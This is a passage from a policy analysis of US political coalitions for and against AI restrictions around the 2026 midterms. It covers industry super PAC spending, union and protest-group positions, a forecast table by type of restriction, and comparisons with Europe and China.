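The AI industry funds both networks, so its total spending does not measure its opposition to rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors, including Anthropic, gave more than $180 million before the midterms. The centre compares this with the cryptocurrency industry's earlier spending against regulation.

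The AI industry's political money has also become a liability. In April the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter urging Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after pressure from technology workers, and his colleague Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, so it can return in 2028.

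### Officials who fear falling behind China

Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Vice President JD Vance shares that concern and also worries that large companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September he said AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse".

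His suspicion is reasonable for rules that require every company to employ lawyers and auditors. It is weaker for a limit on the largest training runs, which only a few rich companies can afford. The argument about China is stronger, because a country that stops alone gives up its lead without making anybody else stop, but it has much less force against age limits or local planning rules.

In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans called competition with China an extremely or very important priority for AI, while about eight in ten said the same of protecting workers. Labow adds that Democrats and Republicans differ more over competition with other countries and over environmental harm than over human control. A campaign that stresses the climate may therefore lose Republicans who might support one about jobs.

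### AI companies that ask for limits

In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies endorsed slowing down so that regulation could catch up. OpenAI said it would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and support some state laws. It also promised to help build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But OpenAI's president had been one of the main donors to a network that wants light regulation, so a company, its executives and its investors can evidently be on different sides.

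A company may have honest reasons to ask for a limit that it would not adopt alone. If it stops while its rivals continue, it loses customers and they still build the most dangerous systems. But a company that is ahead could ask for the same limit to protect its position, so the request by itself does not reveal the motive.

State legislators including Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, have asked the companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development and let outsiders verify compliance. Wiener's office describes this as an addition to government rules, not a replacement. A company that accepted independent checks on its next model would be giving up something of value. One that supported national rules only if they cancelled state laws would be much closer to Leading the Future's position.

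The companies might therefore support a shared limit on training, but they would probably oppose siting bans and broad liability. Judging by the pressure on Brockman, their staff may be more willing than their investors to accept restrictions.

### People who gain from AI

Construction workers already have jobs that AI restrictions could take away. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that politicians of both parties used to defend data centres partly because they created work for local unions. Construction unions belong to the same federation as the technology institute that signed the declaration. Union leaders can all support protection from automation, but they are unlikely to agree on a ban that would leave electricians and pipefitters with less work.

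Patients have been less visible, and no large patient organisation appears to have made opposing AI restrictions its main cause. That could change if a restriction interrupted treatment, as happened in Alabama's IVF dispute. A halt on stronger models could also provoke a campaign like the one for stem cell research if researchers persuaded patients that the halt would delay a cure.

Chatbot users may also oppose restrictions that take away something they use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users who were attached to it objected, so the company restored it for paying customers within days. Legislators can reduce this kind of opposition by making exceptions, as New York City did for pupils with disabilities.

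### Disagreements among protest groups

PauseAI, founded in 2023, organises volunteers in more than 15 countries and wants a binding international treaty to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. It rejects a pause by one country alone. By mid-2026 it had spent less than $600,000, under 0.5 per cent of what Leading the Future had raised. Its largest protest by then, in London, had drawn about 300 people. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach.

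PauseAI distances itself from general hostility to AI because it fears that the public will see it as anti-technology. It also refuses to work with anyone who advocates violence. These positions make it a more acceptable partner for scientists and legislators, but it may recruit fewer of the artists and workers who are angry about AI in general.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation*, by contrast, proposes combining limits on data centres with bans on harmful uses by local governments. It focuses mainly on poor people, immigrants and communities of colour, who may lose health care or unemployment benefits because of an automated decision. Someone with this view could think a treaty about future superintelligence does little for people already harmed by existing systems. A PauseAI member could reply that fixing a benefits system does not matter much if people lose control of AI altogether.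 The two can support the same bill but would spend a limited budget differently.

Campaigners also disagree about where to apply pressure. David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that stopping AI requires control of chips rather than data centres. A company that cannot build a data centre in one town can build it in another, whereas very few factories make the most advanced chips. Although chips are the better target for stopping AI, they are less useful for recruiting people, because export controls don't affect residents locally as data centres do. A movement could use local disputes to find members and then ask them to support controls on chips, though many residents joined those disputes only to protect their own water and bills.

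### Forecast by type of restriction

The forecasts below are for the United States until the end of 2028. High confidence means at least an 80 per cent chance that the main supporters and opponents will still be on the sides shown. Medium means 60 to 80 per cent, and low means less than 60. The forecasts are judgements based on the earlier cases and current alliances, not the output of a statistical model.

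| Restriction | Likely supporters | Likely opponents | Trait that binds supporters | What would split them | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on where data centres go | Residents of both parties, environmental groups, some AI safety campaigners | AI companies, developers, construction unions, officials who want tax revenue | Site or product to target | Lower bills, payments to the town, or a site somewhere else | High |
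| Limits on children's use | Parents, teachers' unions, churches, state attorneys general | AI companies if a rule amounts to a ban, defenders of privacy and free speech | Identifiable victim | Age checks, or a deal that also cancels other state AI laws | High |
| Protection of work and creative rights | Unions, actors, writers, artists | Employers, AI companies, free-market Republicans | Imposed exposure | Union powers, and separate deals with AI companies | Medium |
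| Limits on autonomous weapons | Churches, peace and human rights groups, some AI researchers | Military officials, arms makers, politicians who fear China or Russia | Breach of a sacred boundary | A defensive weapon that saves lives, or a rival that refuses to sign | Medium |
| A halt on training stronger models | AI safety groups, Sanders and some progressives, part of the populist right | The White House, most investors, many national security officials | Dread | Whether to bargain with China or shut it out | Low |

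We can be confident about who will take each side without being confident that a restriction will pass. Trump can veto federal bills until January 2029, as Bush vetoed the stem cell bills, so states and towns will probably pass more restrictions than Congress.

Local rules on where data centres can be built have the best prospects because residents can win them without agreeing about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites, 42 per cent of registered voters said that limiting data centre construction was very important or their most important issue. The alliance of residents opposing data centres will weaken wherever a company pays for its own power, but opponents of new proposals in other towns are likely to replace the members it loses.

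Child safety is the most likely subject for a federal law, since Trump has exempted it from his campaign against state AI rules. That also makes it useful to people who want to cancel those rules, because Congress could offer parents a child safety law in return for accepting a block on all other state AI rules. Garcia has already rejected a bargain of this kind, saying, "we don't trade lives". Other parents might accept one if they thought it was the only way to get a law.

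Protecting people's work is a widely supported goal, but supporters may disagree about how to do it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. A conservative driver may want a ban on such trucks, while the AFL-CIO wants more power for unions, which most Republicans in Congress oppose. Individual deals could also divide supporters. The teachers' unions have already reached an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training, and artists who secure payment for their work may lose interest in a stricter law.

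Catholic teaching gives religious opponents of autonomous weapons a clear principle, but support for military AI depends partly on whom people fear. Jungherr and colleagues found that people with more hawkish views were more supportive. Anthropic has been in a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits it wanted to place on military uses, so an AI company could end up on the same side as peace groups.

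Support for a halt on training is the hardest to forecast because it is broad among the public but untested. The case for a halt also relies on a warning about the future, which Harrison's cases suggest mobilises people less well than an accusation of injustice. In August Sanders asked the chief executives to stop building "machines that humans cannot control" (Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026)), and leading Democrats avoided taking a position. But most Democrats had rejected his proposal for a data centre moratorium in late 2025, and by the following summer candidates from both parties wanted state-level pauses. Democrats may shift on a training halt too, although pausing data centre construction would harm the country much less than pausing a technology that its rivals are developing.

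### Europe and China

European campaigners can draw on more existing law than American ones. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and regulates many others according to risk. In Germany, elected works councils have a legal say over technology that can monitor employees, so unions there can restrict AI at work without a new statute. Amsterdam paused new data centres in 2019, long before they became an issue in most American towns. Local siting and workplace rules in Europe are therefore likely to lead to more negotiation and less national conflict than in the United States.

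Military AI is different because the AI Act exempts it and many Europeans feel threatened by Russia. Jungherr and colleagues found that Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. European governments may support a treaty on autonomous weapons in principle but resist one that Russia does not sign.

A halt on AI training has no strong base of support in Europe yet. When PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, agreed with the group but asked it for more public support. Europe has fewer leading AI companies, so a halt would do less economic harm there, but some governments want to catch up and would see it as making the American lead permanent.

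The Chinese government can restrict AI without pressure from a movement. It decides which restrictions to adopt, and independent groups have little opportunity to campaign for others. In Kitschelt's terms, China has a closed political system with a strong capacity to carry out policy. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people, including protections for children.

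The most likely domestic supporters of a shared limit on training are the Chinese scientists who have signed international warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. The most likely opponents are officials who want to catch up with the United States. American export controls strengthen their case because they can say that the United States wants China to stop rather than cooperate. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia by mid-2026, so public pressure is unlikely to decide the outcome there.

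### Events that would change the forecast

An accident that killed many people and clearly resulted from an AI system acting on its own would most strengthen support for a halt. The anti-nuclear cases suggest that the accident's effect would depend on whether campaign groups already had members and had already decided to oppose the technology. If China's government were responsible for the system, Americans might instead demand faster development.

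A verified agreement between the United States and China would remove the main argument against a halt and the main disagreement between Sanders and Bannon's supporters. A clear Chinese lead in AI would strengthen both. A sharp rise in unemployment that economists blamed on AI would probably make jobs the central issue and would bring in people who have never thought about superintelligence.

If patients credited AI with a cure, opponents of restrictions would have sympathetic people to represent their side, which they now lack. Violence by activists could also hurt the protest groups, including those that condemned it.

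Party politics could change every row of the table. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. The Economic Policy Institute cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats wanted to keep existing rules on AI security. If the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 made a halt a central promise, many Republicans might turn against it, as Republican support for school vaccine requirements fell after the COVID-19 mandates. That would be less likely if a Republican candidate broke with Trump over AI.
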